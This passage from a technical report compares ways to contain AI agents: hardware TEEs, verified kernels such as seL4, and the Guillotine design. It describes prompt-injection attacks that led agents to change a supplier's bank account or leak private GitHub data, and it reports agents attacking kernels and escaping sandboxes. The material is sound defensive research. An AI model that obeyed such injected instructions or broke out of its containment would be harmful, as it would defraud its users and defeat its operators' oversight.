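| StackWarp | Integrity on AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Microcode, July 2025; turning SMT off also works |

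AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp's severity at 3.2 out of 10, on the assumption that it causes no loss of confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with the theft of a private key. AMD lists minimum microcode versions for most of the affected processors, so customers can check for the fix in an attestation report.

All three attacks require control of the hypervisor, so an agent confined to a VM can't carry them out. They threaten the agent's secrets and those of anyone who sends prompts to a "confidential" model service.

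### The vendors' position and constant-time code

AMD fixed SKYFALL and StackWarp, which let the host read or change a VM's state directly. For leaks through patterns of memory use, both Intel and AMD recommend software defences. Intel's *TDXRay* notice (2026) describes the attack as "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources, which software inside the VM can prevent by following Intel's guidance. AMD's own *TDXRay* notice (2026) places all the techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model and recommends constant-time algorithms. AMD takes the same view in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* of attacks that use the processor's controls for dividing cache and memory bandwidth.

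This exclusion is harder to defend than the one for physical attacks. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the server, and the attacker is the hypervisor, which confidential VMs are supposed to guard against. The vendors can reply that shared caches are a large part of what makes processors fast, and that no mainstream server processor prevents such leaks. Intel has also gone beyond its stated threat model by blocking single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a VM after every instruction to observe it more precisely. In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues then found new ways to single-step a VM.

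Constant-time code performs the same operations and reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. This works well in cryptography, where the secret is a short key and a specialist can rewrite the few functions that use it. With a language model, the secret is all the text going in and coming out, and many parts of the software handle it:

- The tokenizer can be fixed. A simple constant-time version would read all of Llama 3.2's roughly 128,000 table entries for every lookup. Hornetz and colleagues built a more efficient one and call its overhead acceptable, because running the model takes much longer.
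- The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used cache traces of this step on locally run models to recover both prompts and answers.
- Turning the model's output back into text requires another table. Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, recovered generated text from this step, which standard software for running models includes.

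An agent runs whatever tools it chooses, such as compilers, databases and browsers. Their memory accesses depend on their data almost everywhere, and nobody is going to rewrite them all as constant-time code. Constant-time code also doesn't protect against StackWarp, which changes data instead of observing it, or against a covert channel, where the agent controls the sending program.

Changes to the hardware would help more. Hornetz and colleagues propose changing Intel's caches to keep separate copies of data for different encryption keys, which would remove two of the four signals TDXRay uses. Until then, they suggest running a monitor inside the VM to look for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that the attack causes. The monitor could stop the model before it processes more prompts, but the host may already have read the earlier ones.

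## Ways to combine a small verified kernel with a hardware TEE

seL4 protects a machine from the programs that run on it, while a TEE protects a VM from the machine's host. An operator who wants both has to decide where in the machine to put the verified code, and that choice determines which attacks it can stop. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Attacks it should stop | What has to work correctly | Main weakness |
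|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 as the hypervisor beneath ordinary VMs | Agent's VM against the rest of the machine | seL4, its boot and set-up code, the hardware | Whoever controls the machine can read and change the agent's VM |
| seL4 inside a confidential VM | Host against the VM, and agent against a guard in the same VM | seL4, the TEE's hardware and firmware | No verified configuration fits |
| Verified monitor between the host and confidential VMs | Host against the VMs, and VMs against one another | The monitor, the firmware beneath it, the TEE's hardware | The agent can still attack the host |
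| Guard VM that handles all the agent's input and output | Agent and host against the guard, even if they cooperate | All the guard's software, the TEE's hardware and firmware | The guard runs a lot of unverified software |

### seL4 as the hypervisor

In this arrangement, seL4 replaces Linux and KVM, and the agent runs in a Linux VM on top. To reach another VM, the agent has to take over its own guest kernel, then the program that manages its VM, and then seL4. On 64-bit Arm, taking over seL4 would require one of the integrity proof's assumptions to be false.

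This is the most mature of the four arrangements, because seL4 is already in use. Heiser reports that the carmaker NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the US military research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody succeeded. The test took place five years before AI models could break into a hardened network without help, so it is weak evidence that seL4 would withstand today's agents.

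The arrangement suits an operator who owns the machine and wants to inspect the agent's memory, but it gives no protection against a cloud provider. It also scales poorly. *Microkernel Construction seL4* (Reusch, Hille and colleagues, 2026) explains that the multicore version of seL4 puts a single lock around the whole kernel, which severely limits performance on large machines. An operator who wants to run dozens of agents on one server would therefore lose speed as well as the proofs, at least until the multikernel is ready.

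### seL4 inside a confidential VM

A guard that shares a guest kernel with the agent is only as safe as that kernel. If the guest kernel were seL4, the guard and the agent could run in separate protection domains, while the TEE protected both from the host.

seL4's existing verified configurations don't fit the role of a confidential VM's kernel. On Arm CCA, that kernel runs at privilege level EL1, and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) runs above it at EL2. seL4's verified 64-bit Arm configuration is a hypervisor and needs EL2. On x86, the functional correctness proof applies only with VM support off, so the agent would have to run directly on seL4, without Linux. A guest kernel on SEV-SNP also has to confirm its pages and mark which ones it shares with the host, and seL4 would need new, unverified code for that.

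VeriSMo (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a verified kernel in this position. It is a security module that runs inside an SEV-SNP VM at a higher privilege level than the Linux guest, and it trusts neither Linux nor the host. It confirms pages on Linux's behalf, extends runtime measurements and holds encryption keys. It can also lock the guest kernel's code so that nothing in Linux can alter it. It does not filter files or network traffic, so an agent would still need a guard to do that.

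The host can interrupt such a module between any two instructions and change which physical page an address maps to. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the proof in two. The first part models the hardware and shows that the host cannot break the VM's confidentiality or integrity as long as the module meets certain conditions at each hardware operation. The second uses Verus, an automatic verification tool for Rust, to show that the module's code always meets those conditions.

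This work exposed a flaw in a similar module from AMD. A malicious host that cooperated with the guest kernel could make the module give the guest a page that held one of the module's own secrets. The module had checked that the page's address belonged to the guest, but the host had since mapped that address to a different physical page. AMD fixed the flaw after a report in May 2023, and the remedy is to clear each page before handing it over. AMD had written its module in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but not a mistaken assumption about the host. An agent that had taken over its guest kernel could exploit such a flaw if the host helped it.

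Microsoft describes VeriSMo as a research prototype (*VeriSMo Research Prototype*). Mainstream Linux did not support the interrupt protection VeriSMo relies on, so the team used Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor and a modified Linux guest.

### A verified monitor between the host and the VMs

A monitor of this kind runs at a higher privilege level than the host. The host still allocates memory and processor time to each VM, but it must go through the monitor for any change that affects a VM's private memory. The monitor can be small because it only checks and makes these changes, leaving scheduling, drivers and device emulation to the host.

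#### Komodo

*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) criticizes Intel's SGX for building the rules for managing enclaves into the processor, which means each fix or new feature has to wait for new chips. Intel specified a second version of SGX in October 2014, but three years later it had still not announced a processor that supported it. Komodo needs only basics such as isolated memory, a root of trust and random numbers from the hardware, and puts the rest into a monitor written in verified assembly code. Ferraiuolo and colleagues later added memory management similar to that of the second SGX version in about six person-months.

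Komodo also shows that small size alone is not enough for security. The team first wrote an unverified version with about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly, and verification later revealed critical security bugs in it. One function took two page numbers and checked that both pages were free, but nobody had considered that a caller might give the same page twice. The team still found bugs when it ran the verified version, all in trusted code or in parts that the specification did not fully describe. The same is true of the bugs found in seL4's verified configurations.

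Ferraiuolo and colleagues tested Komodo on a Raspberry Pi 2, which cannot isolate the monitor's memory, and they concede that the prototype offers "no practical security". The monitor and its enclaves can use only one core. Microsoft's *Project Komodo* page says that nobody maintains the code any more.

#### SeKVM

In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) protected whole VMs on Arm processors that had no TEE for VMs. KVM and the Linux code it depends on have more than two million lines, too many to verify in practice, so the researchers split KVM into a core of 3,800 lines and an untrusted remainder that includes the host's Linux kernel. They then proved, in the proof assistant Coq, that an attacker who controls the remainder cannot read or change a VM's private data. The work took two person-years.

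The proof covers several cores, which makes page tables harder to reason about. If a hypervisor means to map page 700 into VM A but briefly writes page 701 into the entry before correcting it, A can read page 701 in the meantime if it is running on a second core. Earlier refinement methods would have accepted this code because the finished table is right. Li and colleagues fixed this by requiring the specification to include every intermediate change that another core could observe. Proofs about seL4 on one core don't need this, which is part of why they can't simply be extended to several.

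SeKVM uses an IOMMU to protect against malicious devices. Its proof does not cover side channels and assumes that the machine is free of attackers when it starts, so SeKVM would need measured boot to show a remote customer that this assumption held.

#### The Realm Management Monitor

Arm designed CCA around the same division of labour. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) verifies an early prototype of the RMM and the monitor firmware beneath it. The proof compares the real system with an ideal machine in which every confidential VM has physically separate memory. It has 43 layers of specification, but to know what it guarantees, a reader has to trust only the roughly 200 lines that describe the ideal machine.

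This proof goes further than seL4's in some respects. It covers several cores and the assembly code, and it shows that the firmware always invalidates the TLB after it removes a mapping. Checking the assembly code revealed a serious bug in which the firmware returned control to the hypervisor without clearing registers that could still hold a VM's data. seL4's register flaw of 2026 was in the same kind of code. Another bug in the prototype let the hypervisor swap one page of a VM's private memory for another.

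The RMM has changed since the 2022 prototype. Arm has verified the RMM's specification and a C implementation with other tools, according to slides by Vafeiadi Bila (2024). Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026) documents the open-source version, and contributors were still updating that documentation in April 2026. A proof of the prototype doesn't automatically apply to later code, so a customer would need to know which version a machine runs and what Arm has proved about it.

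CCA also protects confidential VMs from the host more than it protects the host from them. Confidential VMs can access ordinary memory because they need to share buffers with the host, and the RMM maps whichever ordinary pages the hypervisor offers. If a faulty hypervisor offered a page of its own kernel as a shared buffer, an agent in the confidential VM could overwrite it, and neither the RMM nor the granule check would prevent this.

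#### The four verified systems compared

| System | What it protects | Size | What the proof covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Enclaves, from the operating system and each other | 2,710 lines of code | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity on one core | Unmaintained |
| SeKVM | VMs, from the Linux host and each other | 3,800 lines of code | Correctness of the core, and confidentiality and integrity of VM data on several cores | Research system whose methods fed into the RMM proof |
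| RMM | Confidential VMs, from the host and each other | About 200 lines of trusted specification | Correctness of the RMM and monitor firmware, and confidentiality and integrity on several cores | Proof of an early prototype; the open-source version is still developing |
| VeriSMo | Security module, from the host and the guest kernel | 3,205 lines of core code, about 7,900 in all | Functional correctness, information flow, confidentiality and integrity | Research prototype |

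All four proofs leave out timing leaks through the processor's caches. The RMM and VeriSMo proofs also leave out physical attacks on memory, and Komodo covers those attacks only if the hardware encrypts memory or keeps it on the chip.

### A guard in its own VM

Airlock, the system with a second confidential VM for the guard, assumes the strongest attacker. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls its guest kernel and that the host may be helping it. The agent's VM has no usable network or storage device, so its requests for either have to go through the guard.

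This moves the software that the agent can attack from the host into the guard. The guard's kernel, its policy checks and the code that emulates the agent's devices all have to handle hostile input correctly. If the agent takes over the guard, it gets the guard's passwords and can ignore its policies. The host still emulates a few device registers, so some of the agent's actions reach it, and a cooperating agent and host could pass data through those registers or through timing.

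Airlock's designers modified the RMM it depends on, and the 2022 proof does not cover their changes. Running the guard on seL4 would be the obvious improvement, since a guard needs far fewer features than an agent, but it would require a verified seL4 configuration that fits inside a confidential VM, and none exists.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes designing a hypervisor and its hardware together to contain a hostile AI model. The design calls for a new kind of processor and is not a working system.

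The model and the hypervisor would run on different cores, with separate caches and memory. The model's cores would have no wired connection to the hypervisor's memory, so a wrong page-table entry could not expose that memory to the model. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, read its memory, erase traces it had left in the processor or cut its power. To use a device, the model would write a request into a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor would check the request and operate the device itself. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor formally verified and cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible.

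The design also includes physical controls, which range from reversibly disconnecting the cables to destroying the data centre. Seven administrators would vote on changes to the restrictions, with three votes needed to tighten them and five to loosen them.

Separate cores would remove many of the timing leaks in today's processors. Deciding when to act is harder. Guillotine depends on a detector of bad behaviour working correctly, but the paper treats that detector as a black box. The design also prevents the model's cores from creating new executable code. That suits a fixed model, but a coding agent would have to compile and run its programs elsewhere. An operator can get part of the benefit today by running the agent and its guard on separate machines.

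### Has anyone joined all the parts?

None of these systems combines a verified seL4 configuration with a TEE, an IOMMU and memory encryption. A less well-known system may, but seL4's proofs could not cover all of it because no verified configuration includes IOMMU code. VeriSMo comes closest on real hardware. It runs verified code on an AMD processor that encrypts memory and checks device accesses, but that code is not seL4 and does not confine the agent.

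On Arm, the best combination may be to put the agent in an ordinary VM on seL4 and the guard in a confidential VM. To read the guard's passwords, the agent would have to get past both seL4's page tables and the granule check. seL4 would also protect the rest of the machine, which CCA does not do well. If the agent broke seL4, it could use the network card without the guard's approval, but it would still not have the passwords.

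Building this would take considerable work. KVM needed about 3,000 lines of changes to run confidential VMs. On seL4, some of the equivalent code could run in user mode, but the kernel would probably need changes too, and someone would have to extend the proofs.

### Which layer stops which flaw

A second layer helps only if it still works when the first one fails. The table covers an attack on a confidential VM's private memory on a machine that runs seL4 as its hypervisor. "Shares" means the same flaw also undermines that layer.

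| Flaw | Verified seL4 | Ownership table | IOMMU | Memory encryption | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mapping | Stops | Stops | No effect | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Rogue device | Shares | Stops | Stops | Limits the damage | No effect |
| Skipped measurement | Shares | Shares | Shares | No effect | Shares |
| Stale memory | Shares | Stops software attacks, shares hardware ones | Shares | No effect | Shares |
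| Timing leak | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The combination protects best against a wrong mapping, because seL4's proof and the ownership table work in quite different ways. The two barriers against a rogue device are less independent, because on AMD the IOMMU also carries out the ownership check for devices. BreakFAST switched off that check, so one flaw defeated both barriers. seL4's protection fails too, because a device that can write anywhere can overwrite the kernel.

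A skipped measurement can undermine seL4, the ownership table and the IOMMU together, because all three depend on correct settings at startup. Stale memory can also undermine several protections at once, because page tables, ownership tables and recorded measurements are all stored in memory.

Nothing in the table stops a timing leak, and seL4's time protection is not yet ready to fill that gap.

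### When the risks multiply

People often justify layers by multiplying small probabilities. If an attacker has to defeat both the kernel and the hardware, then:

P(both fail) = P(kernel fails) × P(hardware fails, given that the kernel failed)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the kernel has a 1% chance of failing in a year and the hardware a 2% chance. If the failures are independent, a kernel failure doesn't make a hardware failure any more likely. Now suppose half of all kernel failures come from a flaw in shared firmware that always defeats the hardware protection too. In the other half, the hardware still fails 2% of the time.

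| | Independent failures | Shared firmware causes half of the kernel failures |
|---|---|---|
| P(kernel fails) | 1% | 1% |
| P(hardware fails, given that the kernel failed) | 2% | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 2% = 51% |
| P(both fail) | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | 0.51%, or about 1 in 196 |

If the failures are independent, the hardware makes a breach 50 times less likely. With the shared firmware, it only about halves the risk. Making the hardware ten times more reliable would barely help, because the chance of a breach would still be 0.501%. If shared firmware caused a tenth of the kernel failures instead of half, that chance would fall to 0.118%, or about 1 in 850. Money spent on the shared parts would therefore reduce the risk much more than money spent on more reliable hardware.

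Shared firmware is a realistic example. On Arm, the monitor firmware runs beneath both seL4 and the RMM and can reach all memory, so a flaw in it could defeat both. The 2022 proof covered a prototype of this firmware, which is a good reason to extend such proofs to the versions manufacturers ship.

The two failures are even less likely to be independent when the attacker is an AI agent. An agent skilled enough to find a flaw in seL4's unverified code may well find one in the firmware too. Breaking the kernel also gives the agent the access that BreakFAST and Staleus require, so on an unpatched AMD server the second probability could be close to 100%.

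The multiplication also applies only where both layers block the same attack. If seL4 runs inside a confidential VM, it protects the guard from the agent, while the TEE protects the VM from the host. If either layer fails, the guard is exposed to the agent or the host. With the same illustrative numbers and independent failures, the chance that at least one layer fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%, which is higher than the risk from either layer alone. The combination may still be worthwhile because it defends against two attackers, but it doesn't make either defence stronger.

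## Running teams of AI agents on seL4

In November 2026, Alhindi published what appears to be the first system that runs teams of AI agents on seL4. Agent frameworks typically put all their agents and tools in one process, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains the whole team's access. Alhindi's system gives each agent and each tool its own protection domain. The kernel limits which tools an agent can use and which other agents it can contact, regardless of the model's output.

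### The accounts-payable team

The main example is a team that pays suppliers for a small firm. It has five agents, all using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The five tools are an inbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger of who did what, and the bank. An invoice goes through the team like this:

1. The user tells the coordinator agent to process the mailbox, and the coordinator hands the job to the invoice agent.
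2. The email agent, which alone has access to suppliers' emails, passes the invoices to the invoice agent.
3. The invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts.
4. The approval agent approves the payment at the bank.
5. The payment agent makes the payment.

#### Tool calls and badges

To call a tool, an agent puts a short message in the processor's registers and invokes its capability for the channel to that tool. The kernel checks the capability, switches to the tool and returns the tool's reply. If the agent has no channel to the tool, the kernel refuses the call. The email agent's only tool channel leads to the inbox, so it can't make a payment even if an email contains instructions to pay someone.

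The bank has a separate channel for each of its four functions: reporting its status, adding a payee, approving a payment and making one. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both. This separation is weaker than requiring two people, because both agents use the same model and one hidden instruction might work on both.

Splitting access could also have limited a 2025 attack on an agent working with GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent read a planted message in a public project and copied private data into public view, which it could do because its access token covered every project. On seL4, the token could stay inside a tool's protection domain, and an agent that reads public messages would not need a channel to the private projects.

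Tools also need to identify the agent calling them. A capability for a channel can carry a badge, a number fixed when the capability is created. The kernel passes the badge to the tool with every call, and the caller can't change it. The tool looks the badge up in a table that lists the agent and function for each number. If an attacker takes over the invoice agent and claims to be the approval agent, the ledger still records the call as coming from the invoice agent.

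#### Delegation links

Agents don't call each other this way, because a caller has to wait for the reply and an agent may need minutes to finish a task. They use delegation links instead. A link consists of two regions of memory that only two agents share:

| Region | Agent that hands out the work | Agent that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Can read and write | Can only read |
| Reply | Can only read | Can read and write |

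Each agent can identify a message's sender by the memory region the message appears in. The agents share no message system, so two agents without a link can't send each other messages directly. They can still pass text through a tool that both use, such as the ledger.

#### Time budgets and the supervisor

Each agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds of processor time per scheduling period. Tools have no budget of their own and use the caller's. An attacker who floods the bank with calls therefore uses up only the calling agent's budget, and the other agents still get theirs.

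A separate program, the supervisor, can stop any agent without affecting the rest. If an agent tries to write to a region it may only read, the kernel reports the fault to the supervisor, which keeps that agent stopped. The coordinator can also have the supervisor stop an agent, so an attacker who fools the coordinator could shut down the other agents.

### Checking the team before it starts

The kernel doesn't check the content of the messages that agents exchange. A hidden instruction in an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator, and the kernel permits every step. An operator therefore needs to know what the agents can do together as well as what each can do alone.

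Alhindi starts from a rule of thumb in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- U: it reads untrusted input.
- P: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should run under human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

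Alhindi extends the rule from single agents to teams. Because Microkit systems are fixed in advance, a program can work out all the possible paths before anything runs:

1. For each agent a, it lists F(a), the functions that a can call, and labels them U, P or C.
2. It draws an arrow x → y if agent x can pass text to agent y, either through a delegation link or through a tool that x writes to and y reads from.
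3. It follows the arrows from every agent with a U function to find R(U), the agents that untrusted text can reach. It does the same from agents with a P function to find R(P), the agents that private data can reach. Both sets include the agents where the search starts.

The two versions of the rule are then:

an agent breaks the rule alone if F(a) includes U, P and C

the team breaks the rule if some agent a is in both R(U) and R(P), and F(a) includes C

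In the accounts-payable team, no agent breaks the rule alone, but four of the five break it as part of the team:

| Agent | Labelled functions it can call | Properties alone | Result in the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox | U | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | Records, ledger | P, C | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | Bank status, add payee, ledger, stop agents | P, C | Breaks it |
| Approval | Records, approve payment, ledger | P, C | Breaks it |
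| Payment | Bank status, make payment, ledger | P, C | Breaks it |

Other research on teams of agents supports looking at the whole system. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works, concludes that security depends on how an attacker's influence passes from one part of the system to another and what access it can gain there.

The check is coarse, however. Text can flow both ways along a delegation link, so if links connect the whole team, untrusted text from one agent can reach all the others. The check then only tests whether the team as a whole has all three properties, and most useful office teams probably do. It also treats the invoice agent, which can only add notes to the ledger, the same as an agent that can make payments. The check is useful mainly because the kernel enforces the channels and links that the check analyses, so agents can't use any others.

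### The test with a malicious email

Alhindi repaired the team by replacing the email agent with an extractor, a small tool that contains no model. The extractor returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email, so no agent reads the rest of the text.

The test used an email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email contained a genuine invoice, said that the supplier had a new bank account, and told any AI assistant to update the account before the invoice was approved. The inbox also held two legitimate invoices from other suppliers.

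| Outcome in 40 runs of each team | Original team | Repaired team |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| The coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 | 0 |
| The team paid the attacker | 0 | 0 |

In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The attacker received no money because the approval agent had already approved each invoice with the old account. The next payment would have gone to the new account.

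Forty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The design of the repaired team is better evidence, since the note has no path to any agent. This protection depends on the extractor working correctly, because the check treats its output as trusted. If one of the four fields could contain free text, an attacker might hide an instruction there.

The repair also works only because this team needs just a few fixed fields. A team that summarises customers' messages has to read the messages themselves, so its designer would have to cut some links between agents or make sure that no agent that the messages can reach has both private data and the power to act.

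### The AgentDojo experiment

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests agents in simulated office, chat, travel and banking environments. It pairs each user task, such as paying a bill, with each attacker's goal in the same environment, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark hides the malicious instruction in data that the agent's tools return. Ordinary program code then checks the environment to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

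Alhindi used the banking and chat environments. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 attacker's goals, and chat has 21 tasks and 5 goals, so there are 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 = 249 attack cases. The experiment ran each case three times in three configurations:

- Stock: the agent ran in the original benchmark, without seL4, and could call every function.
- Unlimited: the agent ran in a protection domain on seL4 with a channel for every function.
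- Designed: the agent ran in a protection domain with channels only for the functions its task needed.

The model saw the full list of functions in all three configurations, so it could try to call functions that the kernel would refuse.

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself. Attacks succeeded in 52% of stock runs and 48% of unlimited runs, and Alhindi attributes the gap to the model's normal variation. Restricting the agent's functions made a large difference:

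| | Unlimited | Designed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The kernel refused all 2,095 calls to functions that the agent didn't hold.

The loss of completed tasks was not statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points, which would matter to users. Some failures happened because the model chose a function the task didn't need and the kernel refused it. An operator would normally show the model only the functions it can use, which might avoid some of these failures.

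#### An attacker who controls the agent's code

A fooled model may follow an instruction badly or not at all, so Alhindi also tested a script that replaced the model and made every call an attack needed, as a malicious plugin might. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. In the designed configuration, the kernel stopped 181 of those attacks (73%), and the other 67 succeeded.

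This result is a better guide to what the kernel can guarantee, because it doesn't depend on how easily someone can fool the model. It also accounts for attackers who improve their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attacks often make defences look much stronger than they are. One filter blocked all the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through once the attacker could adapt. Better wording can't give an agent a capability it lacks, so on these tasks a more persuasive attacker could not do much better than the script's 27%.

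#### Why the remaining attacks succeeded

The kernel refuses every function that the agent doesn't hold, so an attack can succeed only if:

functions the attack needs ⊆ functions the agent holds

All the remaining attacks met this condition. If the user wants a bill paid, for example, the agent needs the function that sends money. The agent's capability for this function doesn't restrict the recipient, so an attacker can use it to send money to a different account. About half of the attacks that succeeded in the designed configuration used this function.

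Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that in 17% of cases across the benchmark's four environments, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. The proportion was higher in the two environments Alhindi used, so Alhindi's results might be better on the full benchmark.

#### How much of the improvement comes from seL4

Limiting an agent's functions also works without a special kernel. In their original tests, Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, and attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. A later analysis of the benchmark's records, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), gives 6.5% for a subset of the tasks. These tests used a different model and selection of tasks, so the results aren't exactly comparable with Alhindi's 7%, but the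 reduction is similar.

The drop from 48% to 7% therefore measures the benefit of least privilege more than the benefit of seL4. The kernel adds enforcement that still works if an attacker controls the agent's code. The script could bypass a filter that ran in the same process as the agent.

### Checking arguments and data flow

Stopping the attacks that use permitted functions requires checking the details of each call. Several systems do this in ordinary software, without a special kernel.

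*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, which uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads untrusted data but can't call tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those tags before each tool call. In the accounts-payable team, the new account number would be tagged as coming from an email, so a rule could stop the coordinator from adding it to the bank's payees.

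FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks data as the agent works. The usual labels, explained in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Labels on individual values are more precise than Alhindi's graph, which treats everything an agent writes as untrusted once untrusted text can reach that agent.

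These systems also have weaknesses. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's first message and doesn't check the agent's final answer for hidden instructions. It can also leak secrets indirectly. For example, if a program repeats a web request a secret number of times, anyone who can see the requests can learn that number by counting them.

A simpler method is to check a call's arguments against fixed rules. *Progent* (2025) does this with rules for each task, which a model can write. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turn an organisation's written policy into rules once, in advance. They compared the two on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

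| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, with rules from a model | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Yu and colleagues, who built NOMOS, tested NOMOS and Progent themselves with a small open model. Progent's own paper reports better results for the system, with 1.0% of attacks succeeding and the agent's task completion rate falling by only about three percentage points.

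NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. This rule blocked every payment to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent money to a known recipient because of a hidden instruction. It also blocked one legitimate payment, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. A fixed rule can't easily distinguish a new supplier's account from an attacker's if both come from a document the agent has just read.

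Argument checks would work well with seL4. Alhindi suggests putting them in a trusted protection domain that no agent can bypass. The payment agent would have a channel only to the checker, which would have the channel to the bank. NOMOS makes each decision in microseconds without calling a model, so the checker would not slow an agent noticeably. The kernel would guarantee every payment went through the checker, but someone would still have to make sure its rules were right.

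*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes building part of this into the operating system, with capabilities that also specify the task an agent may use them for. The code that everyone has to trust would then make more of the judgements, and judging a task's purpose is much harder to specify and prove correct than checking whether a program holds a capability.

### Is kernel escape the wrong threat?

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for developers' own computers, relies on Linux's built-in access controls and treats kernel flaws as out of scope. Wang and Zheng argue that a growing class of agent failures comes from untrusted data rather than untrusted code. On this view, a verified kernel defends against the less important threat, because an agent under prompt injection can do harm without escaping its sandbox.

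Alhindi's results support much of this argument. None of the attacks in either experiment tried to break the kernel, and every successful attack used permitted functions and links. The fix for the accounts-payable team would also have worked on Linux, because it only removed a model from the path of the email.

Sandlock can enforce similar boundaries with much less effort. It runs each stage of a task with its own permissions, so one stage can read private files without network access while another uses the network without being able to read those files. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time and runs common tools such as Python and Node unmodified. It can also change permissions while a program runs, such as by removing network access after the agent has installed its software. Like the seL4 system, it doesn't control what data one stage passes to the next, so Wang and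 Zheng also recommend tracking where data came from.

The objection's weakness is that all of Sandlock's boundaries depend on the Linux kernel. Red Hat (2026) makes the same point about its own agent sandbox, which uses some of the same Linux controls. In tests, that sandbox stopped an agent from sending secrets over the network, but it can't protect against an attack on the kernel that enforces it. OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack in July 2026.

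Wang and Zheng accept part of this, because they recommend a small VM for hostile software from several customers on one machine. Their position makes sense for a developer who mainly fears that an agent will follow a bad instruction. It is much harder to defend when the model can find new flaws in hardened systems, even if the machine has only one user. An operator of such a model needs argument checks against misuse and a stronger kernel to keep the agent from bypassing those checks.

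### Limits of the prototype

The prototype shows that the design works, but it lacks the guarantees that make seL4 attractive. Alhindi ran it on a 64-bit Arm machine emulated by QEMU, using a debugging build of the kernel with the MCS scheduler, which provides the time budgets. seL4's proofs don't cover this configuration, and the proofs about Microkit's set-up are incomplete. An attacker who escaped from QEMU would reach the ordinary host beneath seL4.

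The experiments did not use an IOMMU or TEE. In the accounts-payable system, 11 of the 22 protection domains contain drivers and network software that the design trusts, so on real hardware an attacker who took over a driver could misuse DMA.

The agents reach their model through a relay, a program on the host that holds the access key and can read every conversation. The relay can't call the bank directly, but the agents act on the replies it delivers. Someone who controlled the relay could make the approval agent approve a false invoice and the payment agent pay it, without breaking any of the kernel's rules. Alhindi suggests moving the relay into a Linux VM on seL4. That would protect it from the host's other software, but a flaw in the relay itself would be just as dangerous.

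The AgentDojo permissions were also a best case, because they came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which list exactly the functions each task needs. An operator seldom knows this before the user makes a request, so they would probably grant more functions and let more attacks through. The experiment also changed the permissions for every task, whereas the accounts-payable team keeps the same ones until someone rebuilds the team.

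Fixed teams suit regular jobs such as paying invoices or answering support requests, but some agents create other agents as they work. seL4 allows this too, but the operator would then need to check the team as it changed, not only before startup.

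## Running AI agents in confidential virtual machines

Alhindi's prototype uses seL4 to isolate agents from each other but does not protect them from the underlying machine. Airlock, published in November 2026 by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, relies on hardware protection instead. It runs the agent in one confidential VM and the guard in a second. Both VMs run Linux, so the agent can use ordinary tools.

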